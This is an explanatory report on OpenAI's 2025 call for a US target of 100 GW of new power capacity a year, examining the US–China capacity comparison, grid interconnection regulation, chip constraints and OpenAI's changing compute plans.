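# OpenAI's 2025 call for 100 gigawatts of new US power capacity a year

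## What OpenAI asked the White House to do

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the US government to set a national target of building 100 gigawatts (GW) of new energy capacity every year. AI companies train and run their models in data centers, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city, and OpenAI argued that the US could lose its lead in AI over China if it ran short of power. Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in an 11-page letter to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Lehane wanted the US to close what he called the "electron gap" with China. By his figures, China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 and the US added 51 GW, so the target would roughly double the US pace.

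Lehane was responding to OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which invited companies, academics and the public to name federal rules that needlessly hinder AI. He sent his comments on the day they were due. OSTP mostly had in mind rules that assume a human operator, such as vehicle safety standards built around a driver, and none of its six questions mentions electricity. Permitting rules that slow data center construction fit the request well enough, but a national construction target fits less well because it is not an existing rule to remove.

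The letter is openly a lobbying document, and Lehane told officials that they could reuse his text in their own policies without attribution. He gives no calculation for the 100 GW and does not offer it as a forecast. *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), a public summary that OpenAI released the same day, uses the slogan "Electrons are the new oil" and describes the target as "an ambitious national project."

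### Capacity and electricity

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate of producing or using electricity. It equals one billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of electricity. One gigawatt sustained for all 8,760 hours of a year comes to 8.76 TWh.

When governments and companies report "capacity added", they usually mean nameplate capacity, the most that a power plant or battery can deliver at one moment. Few plants run flat out all year. A plant's capacity factor is its average output over a year divided by its nameplate capacity, so multiplying the nameplate figure by the capacity factor gives the average output. The difference between technologies is large, as a comparison with typical US values shows:

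| | 1 GW of solar | 1 GW of nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| Capacity factor | about 25% | about 90% |
| Average output | 0.25 GW | 0.9 GW |
| Electricity in a year | about 2.2 TWh | about 7.9 TWh |

Batteries complicate the count further because they have a nameplate capacity but generate no electricity, and they give back slightly less than they take in. They still help a grid meet its peak demand, the highest load it has to serve at one time, for example by discharging on a hot evening when solar panels deliver little or nothing.

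The same distinction applies to users of power. A data center's power capacity is the most it can draw, and its average use is lower.

### What the 100 GW covers

Lehane explains the size of the target by saying it would "account for baseline demands and grid retirements, and fuel American AI dominance". Baseline demand is the electricity needed by everything other than AI, from homes to factories. Retirements are permanent closures of power plants, which new capacity must replace before the total can grow. **The 100 GW therefore covers more than AI's needs**, and Lehane does not say how large AI's share would be.

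The figure is a gross total because it includes capacity that replaces closed plants. If builders added 100 GW in a year when plants totaling 15 GW closed, US capacity would rise by 85 GW.

Lehane also does not specify which technologies count as "energy capacity". Elsewhere in the letter, he mentions storage as a candidate for quicker connection to the grid and says that OpenAI is building natural gas and solar projects "behind the meter", meaning on the data center's side of the utility's meter. He does not say whether storage or behind-the-meter projects would count toward the 100 GW. He also does not say what year the country should reach that rate or what year it could stop.

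At the capacity factors above, 100 GW of new nuclear plants would produce almost 790 TWh a year and 100 GW of new solar farms about 220 TWh, while 100 GW of batteries would produce none. An agency that adopted the target would have to decide what counts toward it before it could tell whether the country had met it.

### The measures OpenAI proposed

Lehane grouped the requests under manufacturing, regulation, workers and national security. The national security requests, such as those on safety testing and government purchases of AI, have little to do with power supply. The others appear to address things that slow construction.

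The first requests concern critical equipment, which Lehane writes that buyers often wait more than two years to get. OpenAI wanted Congress to expand the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for semiconductor factories, to cover the chip supply chain, grid components such as transformers, the special steel used in them, AI servers and AI data centers. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for makers of grid parts and for producers of materials such as copper, aluminum and rare earths, where it accused China of distorting the market. It proposed a strategic reserve of these materials, modeled on the country's petroleum reserve, to stabilize prices and give domestic producers a more reliable market.

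The letter also calls for federal loans to finance new transmission lines, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances. It asks for clearer cost-sharing between regions and wider federal authority to approve routes that states have blocked. Lehane cites the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which took 13 years to complete, as an example of the delays.

OpenAI asked for faster permitting reviews under the Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, partly by using AI. It also asked for stricter deadlines for the studies a new power plant must pass before it connects to the grid, and a fast track for projects that are ready to build.

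Lehane wanted regulators to speed up grid connections for curtailable loads, which are power users that can cut their draw on request when the grid is strained. He pointed to the "Connect and Manage" approach of the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, which lets a project connect before all the upgrades for it are complete, provided that it cuts back when the system nears its limits. This may be the most practical idea in the letter, but Lehane does not say whether the 100 GW figure allows for it. Utilities build for peak demand, so a data center that cuts back at the peak reduces the new capacity the country needs.

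To train workers, OpenAI proposed local "AI Hubs" that would link companies with community colleges and trade schools. The hubs would be under state and local management but receive federal money. Lehane singled out transformer manufacturing and high-voltage cable installation as trades where training must expand quickly.

Lehane does not estimate how many gigawatts any of these measures would add. Several would also help OpenAI directly, regardless of how much capacity they added nationally. The company would benefit from a tax credit for data centers, and it says it designs its own data centers to be curtailable.

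### The two economic claims

Lehane supports the request with two numbers. The first is that an initial $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could produce more than 5% in additional GDP growth over three years. This figure comes from an internal OpenAI analysis, and the letter doesn't give its method or assumptions. US GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so if Lehane means that output would end up 5% higher, the gain would be about $1.5 trillion a year, more than the whole investment.

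The letter also says that OpenAI's own building plans over the next five years would require an estimated 20% of the existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics. OpenAI commissioned the analysis behind this estimate, and the letter again does not include the method. Lehane presents the figure as good news about jobs, but it is also a warning about the target. If OpenAI's plans alone would occupy a fifth of these workers, a national program to build 100 GW a year would compete with those plans for the same people.

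Neither analysis gives a reason to choose 100 GW over 70 or 150, because one is about dollars invested and the other is about OpenAI's sites.

### Where the idea came from

The letter was OpenAI's third major statement on the subject in a year. OpenAI (2024) published its first infrastructure blueprint on 13 November 2024. In it, the company proposed "AI Economic Zones", where states would get incentives to speed up permits, and a National Transmission Highway Act for power lines, gas pipelines and data cables. It asked the government to reduce private investors' risk by committing to buy energy from costly projects, and to draw on the Navy's experience with small reactors. It cited estimates that roughly 700 GW of solar, 400 GW of storage and more than 200 GW of wind were waiting for a grid connection, but set no annual target for new capacity.

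By the following autumn, OpenAI was emphasizing the comparison with China. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), its September blueprint, opens with the 429 GW figure and introduces the phrase "Electron Gap". The blueprint contains many of the October requests, including faster permits and quicker connections for data centers that can reduce their consumption, but not the 100 GW target. OpenAI added the target within about a month, without any new analysis of power demand. The blueprint puts all existing US capacity at 1,251 GW, so meeting the target would mean building the equivalent of 8% of that capacity every year.

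### What the government did

OSTP said in its notice that it would not respond to individual submissions, so the consultation would not produce a direct answer to the 100 GW request. The outcome of one narrower request is easier to trace.

On 23 October 2025, four days before Lehane's letter, the Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate transmission of electricity, to start work on a national rule for connecting large power users. Lehane welcomed the proposal. According to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, by the law firm White & Case, the department wanted common standards for users of 20 megawatts (0.02 GW) or more, who would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they required. The department also argued that FERC had jurisdiction over these connections, an authority the commission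 had historically avoided using, but state regulators objected.

FERC collected more than 3,500 pages of comments. In April 2026, it promised to address the department's concerns by the end of June, according to McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders*.

FERC met the deadline, but on 18 June 2026 it issued "show cause" orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction instead of writing the rule. The orders require each operator to defend its existing terms of service or propose better ones. The commission asked for changes in five areas, including faster studies, protection of other customers from the costs of data centers, and new services for flexible loads. These new services are close to what Lehane had requested. According to White & Case, a customer that can limit the power it draws when the grid is strained could take interim service while upgrades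 are under way, or sign up permanently for a service with such limits.

FERC was more cautious about jurisdiction than the department had been, and expressly declined to claim new authority over connections. Its chairman, Laura Swett, argued that six separate orders would bring lasting reform sooner than a general rule. White & Case sees some legal risk in using separate orders, because most of the evidence came from a general rulemaking and may not be enough to support a finding against each operator.

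In the staff presentation *RTO/ISO Show Cause Orders* (2026), FERC kept the Department of Energy's proposal for a national rule open "for further potential action". The June orders cover nearly two-thirds of the electricity load served at rates that FERC regulates, but not ERCOT, the operator that Lehane had presented as the model. The Department of Energy (2026) applauded the orders, although Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had done less than the Trump administration wanted.

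Curtailment remained contested in the following months. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of an earlier plan from PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes the data centers of northern Virginia. PJM had wanted to curtail large loads that came without matching new generation. The commission found that this intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The June orders were milder, asking for services that a flexible customer could choose.

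The major grid operators filed proposals in response to those orders on 16 November, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Three days later, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reported that five had responded. The sixth, the Southwest Power Pool, completed its filings on 19 November, according to an investor newsletter, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026).

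PJM's new plan would study power plants and large users together and cut the process from two years to one. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. In *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026), PJM says that neither generation nor transmission is keeping up with demand, and that the speed of the studies is the part its planners can influence. According to FERC's fact sheet, the June orders required each operator to report how it would secure enough generation for large loads, but did not set an amount for anyone to build.

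## The comparison with China and what the US has built since

Lehane's only evidence for an "electron gap" is that China added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 while the US added 51 GW. Both figures are close to official statistics, but the two countries differ in what they count.

### What each figure counts

China's installed capacity rose by 14.6% in 2024 to just over 3,348 GW, according to National Energy Administration figures reported in Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024*. That is an increase of about 427 GW, and the small difference from 429 GW is probably due to rounding. The increase is net of closures, and REGlobal, a renewable energy publication, also describes the 429 GW as a net figure. China closes few plants, so its gross additions are only slightly higher. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *Renewable energy accounts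 for 56 pct of China's total installed capacity* (2025) that China added 373 GW of renewables, or 86% of all new capacity, which implies gross additions of about 434 GW.

China's total appears to exclude batteries, since its solar, wind, hydropower, nuclear and thermal plants already add up to the whole 3,348 GW. It does include small solar systems. Large solar farms made up only 57% of the 277 GW of new solar, according to *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2024* (Lyu, Xie and colleagues). The other 118 GW or so came from smaller systems, such as those on the roofs of homes and factories. *China’s solar capacity installations grew rapidly in 2024* (Antonio, 2025), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), treats all 277 GW as utility-scale. The survey looks more reliable on this point because it splits the total by type.

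Lehane gives no source for the 51 GW, but it is consistent with the EIA's annual count. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that the US added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002, so the 2024 figure must be below 53 GW. Unlike China's count, the EIA's is gross, includes batteries and leaves out rooftop solar.

After adjusting for these differences, China's total is still about eight times that of the US. US developers added 15 GW of batteries in 2025, and excluding them lowers the year's total from 53 GW to 38 GW. Excluding small solar lowers China's 2024 total from 429 GW to about 311 GW.

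### Where the 12% comes from

Lehane writes that China's new capacity was "more than half of all global electricity growth" and that the US "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%." Most readers would take both proportions as shares of a world total, but 51 GW is also 12% of China's 429 GW. OpenAI uses the second meaning in its public summary of the letter, where it describes the US figure as roughly one-eighth of China's increase. In its September blueprint, however, OpenAI had given 12% as the US share of global electricity growth and cited the International Energy Agency (IEA).

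The IEA summary that OpenAI linked to supports only part of this. *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity* attributes more than half of the global growth in electricity demand in 2024, not capacity, to China, and it gives no 12% share for the US. The IEA's later *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts China's share for 2024 at 52% and that of all advanced economies together at 17%. It also shows that US demand grew by 2.8% that year. The US uses a little over 4,000 TWh annually, so its increase was roughly 115 TWh, or about a tenth of the global increase. As a share of demand growth, 12% is somewhat high but not absurd.

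OpenAI may have calculated the 51 GW from the 12%, because 12% of 429 is 51.5. The figure is also close to what US developers built, so this may be a coincidence. The clearer mistake is presenting new capacity in China as a share of global growth in consumption. *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025), another OpenAI letter to OSTP that December, repeated this mistake along with the "12 percent".

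### From nameplate capacity to average output

Solar makes up most of China's additions. Chinese solar farms and rooftops produce less electricity per gigawatt than US solar farms, which are often in sunnier places and tilt to follow the sun. The table applies typical Chinese capacity factors to the 2024 additions.

| China, added in 2024 | Nameplate (GW) | Typical capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
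|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277 | 14% | 39 |
| Wind | 80 | 24% | 19 |
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 53 | 50% | 26 |
| Hydropower | 14 | 38% | 5 |
| Nuclear | 4 | 90% | 4 |
| Total | 428 | 22% | 93 |

The thermal row is the least certain, because China may use its new coal plants partly as backup for wind and solar. If the coal plants ran at 25% of capacity, the total would be about 80 GW.

In 2025, US developers added 27.2 GW of solar, 15 GW of batteries and about 11 GW of other capacity, mostly wind and gas. At typical US capacity factors, these additions would produce 11 or 12 GW on average, again about 22% of nameplate capacity. The same percentage of Lehane's 51 GW is about 11 GW.

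That leaves about 93 GW for China and 11 GW for the US, so **the ratio stays close to eight to one**, or about seven to one with the lower thermal estimate. China's figure falls because its solar panels produce less, but the US figure falls by about the same proportion because batteries generate nothing.

The size of each country's system matters more. China's additions increased its capacity by 14.6%, while the 51 GW added in the US was about 4% of the 1,251 GW that OpenAI gives for the country. Relative to existing capacity, China was building less than four times as fast as the US.

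The EIA's list of US projects planned for 2026 shows what the conversion means for OpenAI's target:

| US, planned for 2026 | Nameplate (GW) | Typical capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 25% | 10.9 |
| Batteries | 24 | none | 0 |
| Wind | 11.8 | 34% | 4.0 |
| Natural gas | 6.3 | 55% | 3.5 |
| Total, with rounding and minor sources | 86 | 21% | about 18 |

Building 100 GW of the same mix would yield about 21 GW of average output, or some 185 TWh a year. This is less than a quarter of the estimate for China's 2024 additions, so meeting the target would narrow the electron gap but not close it.

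Average output understates the value of batteries because it leaves out their help at peak demand. Developers increasingly build them alongside solar farms. EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026) reports that over 16% of the large-scale solar capacity added by September 2026 shared a site with a working battery, up from 2% in 2017.

### Growth in demand

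China also needs far more new electricity than the US. According to the IEA, Chinese demand grew by 7.0% in 2024 and by 5.1% in 2025, when it passed 9,500 TWh. Those increases were about 590 and 460 TWh, equivalent to 67 and 53 GW of continuous use. US demand grew by 2.8% and then 2%, or roughly 13 and 10 GW, about a fifth of China's increase each year.

China seems to be building power plants ahead of its needs. The plants it added in 2024 could supply perhaps 93 GW on average, while demand rose by 67 GW. In the US, the new plants could supply about 11 GW and demand rose by 13 GW, so existing plants presumably had to run harder. This comparison supports Lehane's worry better than anything else in the official data, though he does not use it.

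Very little of the growth in China's electricity demand comes from AI. The IEA estimates that industry accounted for almost half of the increase from 2022 to 2024, and data centers for about 3%. A third of the industrial growth came from making solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles. In the US, data centers accounted for around half of the increase in demand in 2025. That would be about 40 TWh, more than half of the 70 TWh increase in data center consumption worldwide.

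The phrase "electron gap" recalls the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when American officials warned of a Soviet lead in long-range bombers that turned out not to exist. China really does lead in building power plants, but it is doubtful how much that matters for AI.

### Power or chips

Those who think power will decide the AI race point out that power plants and grid connections can take much longer to arrive than chips. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs and found that people there treated energy "as a given" (Fortune, 2025). In the US, by contrast, Goldman Sachs was warning that a lack of power could choke the industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the US as of May 2025, but called the lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were becoming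 tighter constraints.

The main reply is that China has too few AI chips to make full use of its spare electricity. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, so Chinese companies depend heavily on Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that tracks the growth of AI, studied one of Huawei's largest sites, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. From these they estimated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the servers could use. They put this at up to 286 megawatts (0.286 GW) for four buildings, one of which was not yet running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips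 were probably inside.

Cottier and Bye estimated that the Horinger site was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Their 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

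Comparing two sites cannot establish the national gap. Huawei had placed only about 11% of its main AI chips at Horinger by August 2026, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed it. Estimates of total production are more informative. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer and weaker chips.

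The immediate obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly three times to nine times over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

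The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. That implies Huawei's starting production is less than 0.5% of Nvidia's 2027 output, much lower than Epoch AI's estimate suggests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The think tank also warns that trade could ease China's chip shortage. If the US exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would make China's spare electricity much more useful.

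Analysts also disagree about whether the US has enough power, and China's chip shortage does not settle that question. Epoch AI took it up in a December 2025 newsletter, "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", which is listed in its *AI energy use*. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country already has the electricity and that the difficulty is getting it to the data centers. If so, faster connections would help more than a national target for new plants.

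Others expect a shortfall. The Financial Times estimated that new US data centers would need 44 GW by 2028 and that only about 25 GW would be available in time, according to The Decoder's *Aging power grid puts OpenAI and Microsoft's growth at risk*. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, also think the grid is adding capacity too slowly, but they expect the largest companies to respond by generating power on site. They predict that by 2028 more than half of the data center capacity added each year will be powered this way. Generating power on site would be expensive and awkward, but their forecast suggests that a slow grid will not necessarily stop AI companies from growing.

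### What the US has built since the letter

US developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, 2 GW more than Lehane's figure for 2024. Solar additions fell from 30.8 GW to 27.2 GW, while battery additions set a record. Developers told the EIA they planned to add 86 GW in 2026, which would be the most ever in one year. In nameplate terms, the US would then be adding most of the 100 GW a year OpenAI called for, without a national target.

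Actual construction has been slower. Gearino (2026), in *So Much Solar*, went through the list of every US power plant that opened in the first half of 2026. Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* gives the totals:

| | Planned for all of 2026 (GW) | Opened January–June (GW) | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 11.5 | 26% |
| Batteries | 24 | 8.2 | 34% |
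| Fossil fuels (plan: gas only) | 6.3 | 2.7 | 43% |

Together these come to about 22 GW. To complete the plan, developers would have to open another 51 GW of solar, batteries and gas in six months, as much as Lehane says the country added in all of 2024. A year-end rush is normal in this industry, and REGlobal reports that China connected 113.6 GW in December 2024. Even so, the US will probably fall well short of 86 GW, although it could still add more than it did in 2025.

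The new plants are raising generation. Output from renewables grew by nearly 11% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Slashdot's *America's Solar Power, Wind, and Renewables Beat Growth in Nuclear* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Electrek. Output from gas, nuclear and coal together grew by 9.6 TWh, roughly a tenth as much, which implies that renewables added about 95 TWh, or nearly 15 GW of average output. Some of that increase may be due to weather rather than construction. Lewis (2026), in *Renewables' installed capacity to beat natural gas within a year*, expects renewables to overtake gas in total US capacity by the summer of 2027.

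Plant closures also affect how much capacity the US adds on net. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a study from the Environmental Defense Fund, found that coal plants are now retiring more slowly. More of each year's construction therefore adds to total capacity, at least for as long as the old plants can keep running.

Antonio cites a tracker that listed about 250 GW of Chinese solar under construction at the start of 2025 and nearly 300 GW at earlier stages of development. The projects under construction came to almost five times all the capacity that US developers added in 2025. OpenAI's September count had 33 nuclear reactors under construction in China and none in the US.

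### What holds back construction

Gas would add more average output per gigawatt than wind or solar, and US developers want to build more of it. Taylor and Reolfi calculate that, after allowing for capacity factors, planned gas projects are now comparable to planned wind and solar. But gas turbines are in short supply, and developers are unsure how much of the forecast data center demand will materialize. This helps explain why only 6.3 GW of gas was due in 2026.

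Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also scarce, and both power plants and data centers need them. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own. Money alone does not quickly fix the shortage, because a company that pays more may only move ahead of another buyer in the queue.

Power plants and data centers also face long waits to connect to the grid, which FERC's June orders are meant to shorten. Generating power on site avoids some of the wait but adds to the competition for turbines and other generating equipment.

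The Trump administration wants more electricity for AI, but it has opposed wind and solar projects. In 2025 Congress cut short the tax credits for both, so projects that start construction after 4 July 2026 must begin operating by the end of 2027 to qualify. The government also halted work on several offshore wind farms. Two of them, Vineyard Wind 1 and Revolution Wind, account for about 1.5 GW of the capacity planned for 2026, when their owners hoped to finish them after delays.

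Developers have kept building despite this, as Canary Media's *Solar and storage still dominate US power plant construction* reported in 2026, but they are dropping more projects. Taylor and Reolfi found that developers canceled 13.1 GW of clean power in 2025, or 4.7% of what was planned, compared with 1.5 GW of fossil power, or 2.9%. Solar, batteries and wind make up 93% of the capacity planned for 2026. Gas turbines are in short supply and no large reactors are under construction, so the US has little chance of reaching 100 GW a year soon without solar, batteries and wind.

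## The demand projections behind the figure

Lehane's letter contains no demand forecast and no breakdown of the 100 GW. He quantifies only OpenAI's own AI capacity. He writes that six sites in Stargate, the data center program OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025, had nearly 7 GW of planned capacity, and that the company was on course to secure 10 GW by the end of the year. Both figures are totals for several years of building, so they cannot explain a national target of 100 GW a year.

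OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given other figures before the letter and gave more afterwards. They are easy to confuse because they count different things:

| Date | Figure | Total or yearly | Where | Whose demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2024 | 47 GW through 2030 (Goldman Sachs) | Total | US | All data centers |
| Sept. 2024 | Five to seven sites of 5 GW | Total | US | OpenAI |
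| Nov. 2024 | 100 GW by 2030 | Total | North America | All AI |
| Sept. 2025 | 250 GW by 2033 | Total | Worldwide | OpenAI |
| Oct. 2025 | 100 GW a year (the letter) | Yearly | US | All electricity users |
| Oct. 2025 | 1 GW a week | Yearly rate of 52 GW | Not specified | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | 30 GW by 2030 | Total | Not specified | OpenAI |

### From 5 GW sites to 100 GW by 2030

In September 2024 Altman took a paper to the White House on the benefits of building 5 GW data centers, each using about as much power as Microsoft's entire cloud business did at the time. Fortune (2024) relayed a report that a Japanese official had laughed at the proposal. OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) describes a site with 2 million AI chips that would cost $100 billion and earn $40 billion a year. OpenAI based the size on "computational demand trends for frontier AI models" but did not publish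 the estimate. A source familiar with the plans told Data Center Dynamics that 5 GW was "illustrative of the level of scale" needed.

OpenAI relied on a Goldman Sachs estimate that US data centers would need about 47 GW of additional generating capacity through 2030. Joe Dominguez, head of the power company Constellation Energy, had heard Altman talk about five to seven of the giant sites, or 25 to 35 GW in total. That would be more than half of Goldman's figure for the whole industry, so Altman either expected OpenAI to dominate the market or thought the estimate was too low.

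OpenAI was using a much higher number within two months. On 4 November 2024 it sent its *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth* to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In the response, Benjamin Schwartz wrote that AI models would use tens of gigawatts in the coming years. He expected North America to add about 200 GW by 2030, and wrote that the models "may require 100 GW of that power by 2030".

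Schwartz's 100 GW is the closest thing to a source for the figure in the letter, but it is a total for 2030, or about 17 GW a year when spread over the six years to 2030. Lehane called for building 100 GW every year, which would come to 500 GW in five years.

The two figures are closer than they appear, because Schwartz was describing power that AI would use and Lehane was describing capacity to build. The plants and batteries that US developers planned for 2026 would average roughly 21% of their full output. At that rate, 500 GW of new capacity would deliver about 105 GW, so supplying 100 GW to AI would require building nearly 100 GW a year for five years. But neither Schwartz nor Lehane makes this calculation, and the match may be a coincidence. Supplying AI this way would also leave almost nothing for baseline demand and replacing retired plants, which Lehane says his target covers.

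Schwartz writes that utilities need to add well over 100 GW of peak capacity, but he does not explain how he derived that figure, and it does not fit well with his cost estimate. He puts the investment in new generation at about $50 billion, which is less than $0.5 billion per gigawatt. Spread over Goldman's 47 GW, the same $50 billion comes to about $1 billion per gigawatt, a more realistic price. Schwartz cites a Goldman Sachs report in that paragraph, so he may have combined a cost estimate for one amount of capacity with a demand estimate for another.

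### 250 GW by 2033

In September 2025 Altman told staff that he wanted OpenAI to have 250 GW of computing capacity by 2033, according to Gardizy (2025) in *Special Report*, a newsletter from The Information. That is about a third of peak US electricity demand, although Colvin (2025) reported in Fortune that some of the data centers would be outside the US. Gardizy called the figure "aspirational" and put the cost at $12.5 trillion, based on about $50 billion per gigawatt.

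How fast OpenAI would have to grow depends on where it started. Some accounts of Altman's note put the company at about 0.23 GW at the start of 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Gardizy dates the 0.23 GW to the start of 2024, which fits Friar's series and probably explains the disagreement. If Friar's figures are for the end of each year, the growth needed to reach 250 GW by the end of 2033 is as follows:

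| Starting point | Years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 GW at the start of 2025 | 9 | 2.2 times |
| 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 | 9 | 2.0 times |
| 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 | 8 | 1.8 times |

OpenAI has recently grown faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI also finds that the company tripled its data center power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace it would pass 250 GW in mid-2030. But tripling from 0.6 GW required only 1.3 GW of new capacity. Growing by a factor of 1.8 each year would require about 114 GW of new capacity in 2033 alone, more than Lehane wanted the whole US power industry to build in a year.

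On 29 October 2025, two days after the letter, Altman wrote on X that he would like OpenAI to be able to add 1 GW of computing capacity a week. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*, he also said the company had committed to about 30 GW at a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion. A gigawatt a week is 52 GW a year, and OpenAI would add the equivalent of its entire 2025 capacity every two weeks. At the cost per gigawatt of the existing commitments, this would require about $2.4 trillion a year, though Altman said he wanted the cost to fall greatly first.

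Among OpenAI's figures, only Altman's weekly goal translates to a yearly rate of the same order of magnitude as Lehane's. If all those data centers were in the US, OpenAI's demand there would grow by 52 GW a year. Building 100 GW of new plants a year would not meet that growth with the current mix of plants, because each year's additions would supply only about 21 GW on average. OpenAI has not linked the two figures, and it is hard to tell whether Lehane had Altman's goal in mind.

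### Planned, contracted and running

OpenAI's 2026 plans are more modest. In April it told investors that it was "planning 30GW by 2030", as Tae Kim (2026) reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The company had identified more than 8 GW, and a source told Kim that it could see where another 14 GW would come from, which left about 8 GW to find. Six months earlier Altman had described about 30 GW as already committed, so some of those commitments were probably less firm than "committed" suggests.

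OpenAI's own plan for 2030 makes Altman's goal of 250 GW by 2033 harder to believe. Under that plan, going from 1.9 GW to 30 GW means adding less than 6 GW a year on average, some of it possibly abroad. OpenAI would then have to double its capacity every year for three years to reach 250 GW.

OpenAI often announces capacity that is contracted but not yet built. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* put the company "well beyond halfway" to 10 GW of planned US capacity, with only the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in operation. In April, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed 10 GW, adding over 3 GW in 90 days. That was years ahead of the original 2029 deadline, though a few months later than Lehane had predicted. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that the latest 3 GW was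 contracted capacity, including 2 GW from Amazon. It also reports that an expansion in Texas fell through, and that OpenAI paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway.

OpenAI has signed larger contracts since then. In July it announced a data center in Georgia, which *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) describes as a 3.2 GW project. The utility Georgia Power is to deliver the electricity in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to Qin (2026), a reporter for the Chinese outlet The Paper. In August OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease in Pike County, Ohio, for about 8 GW of power, not counting cooling and other uses beyond the servers. The first 0.8 GW should be ready in 2028, mostly using the existing grid, but the rest depends on new power plants, transmission lines, permits and financing. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center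 campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the cost of the planned power plant at $33 billion.

If neither project was part of the April total, OpenAI now has contracts for more than 21 GW in the US. The last figure it gave for capacity in use appears to be Friar's 1.9 GW for 2025, less than a tenth of that. Much of the difference is still under development, including most of the 6 GW OpenAI has contracted from Oracle, according to Bao and Zhang (2026) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Capacity from smaller deals may come online sooner. In November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply 0.457 GW over six years (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

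In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, well below Altman's $1.4 trillion. By July it had raised the forecast to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports a higher figure, $856 billion, from an investor presentation the same month.

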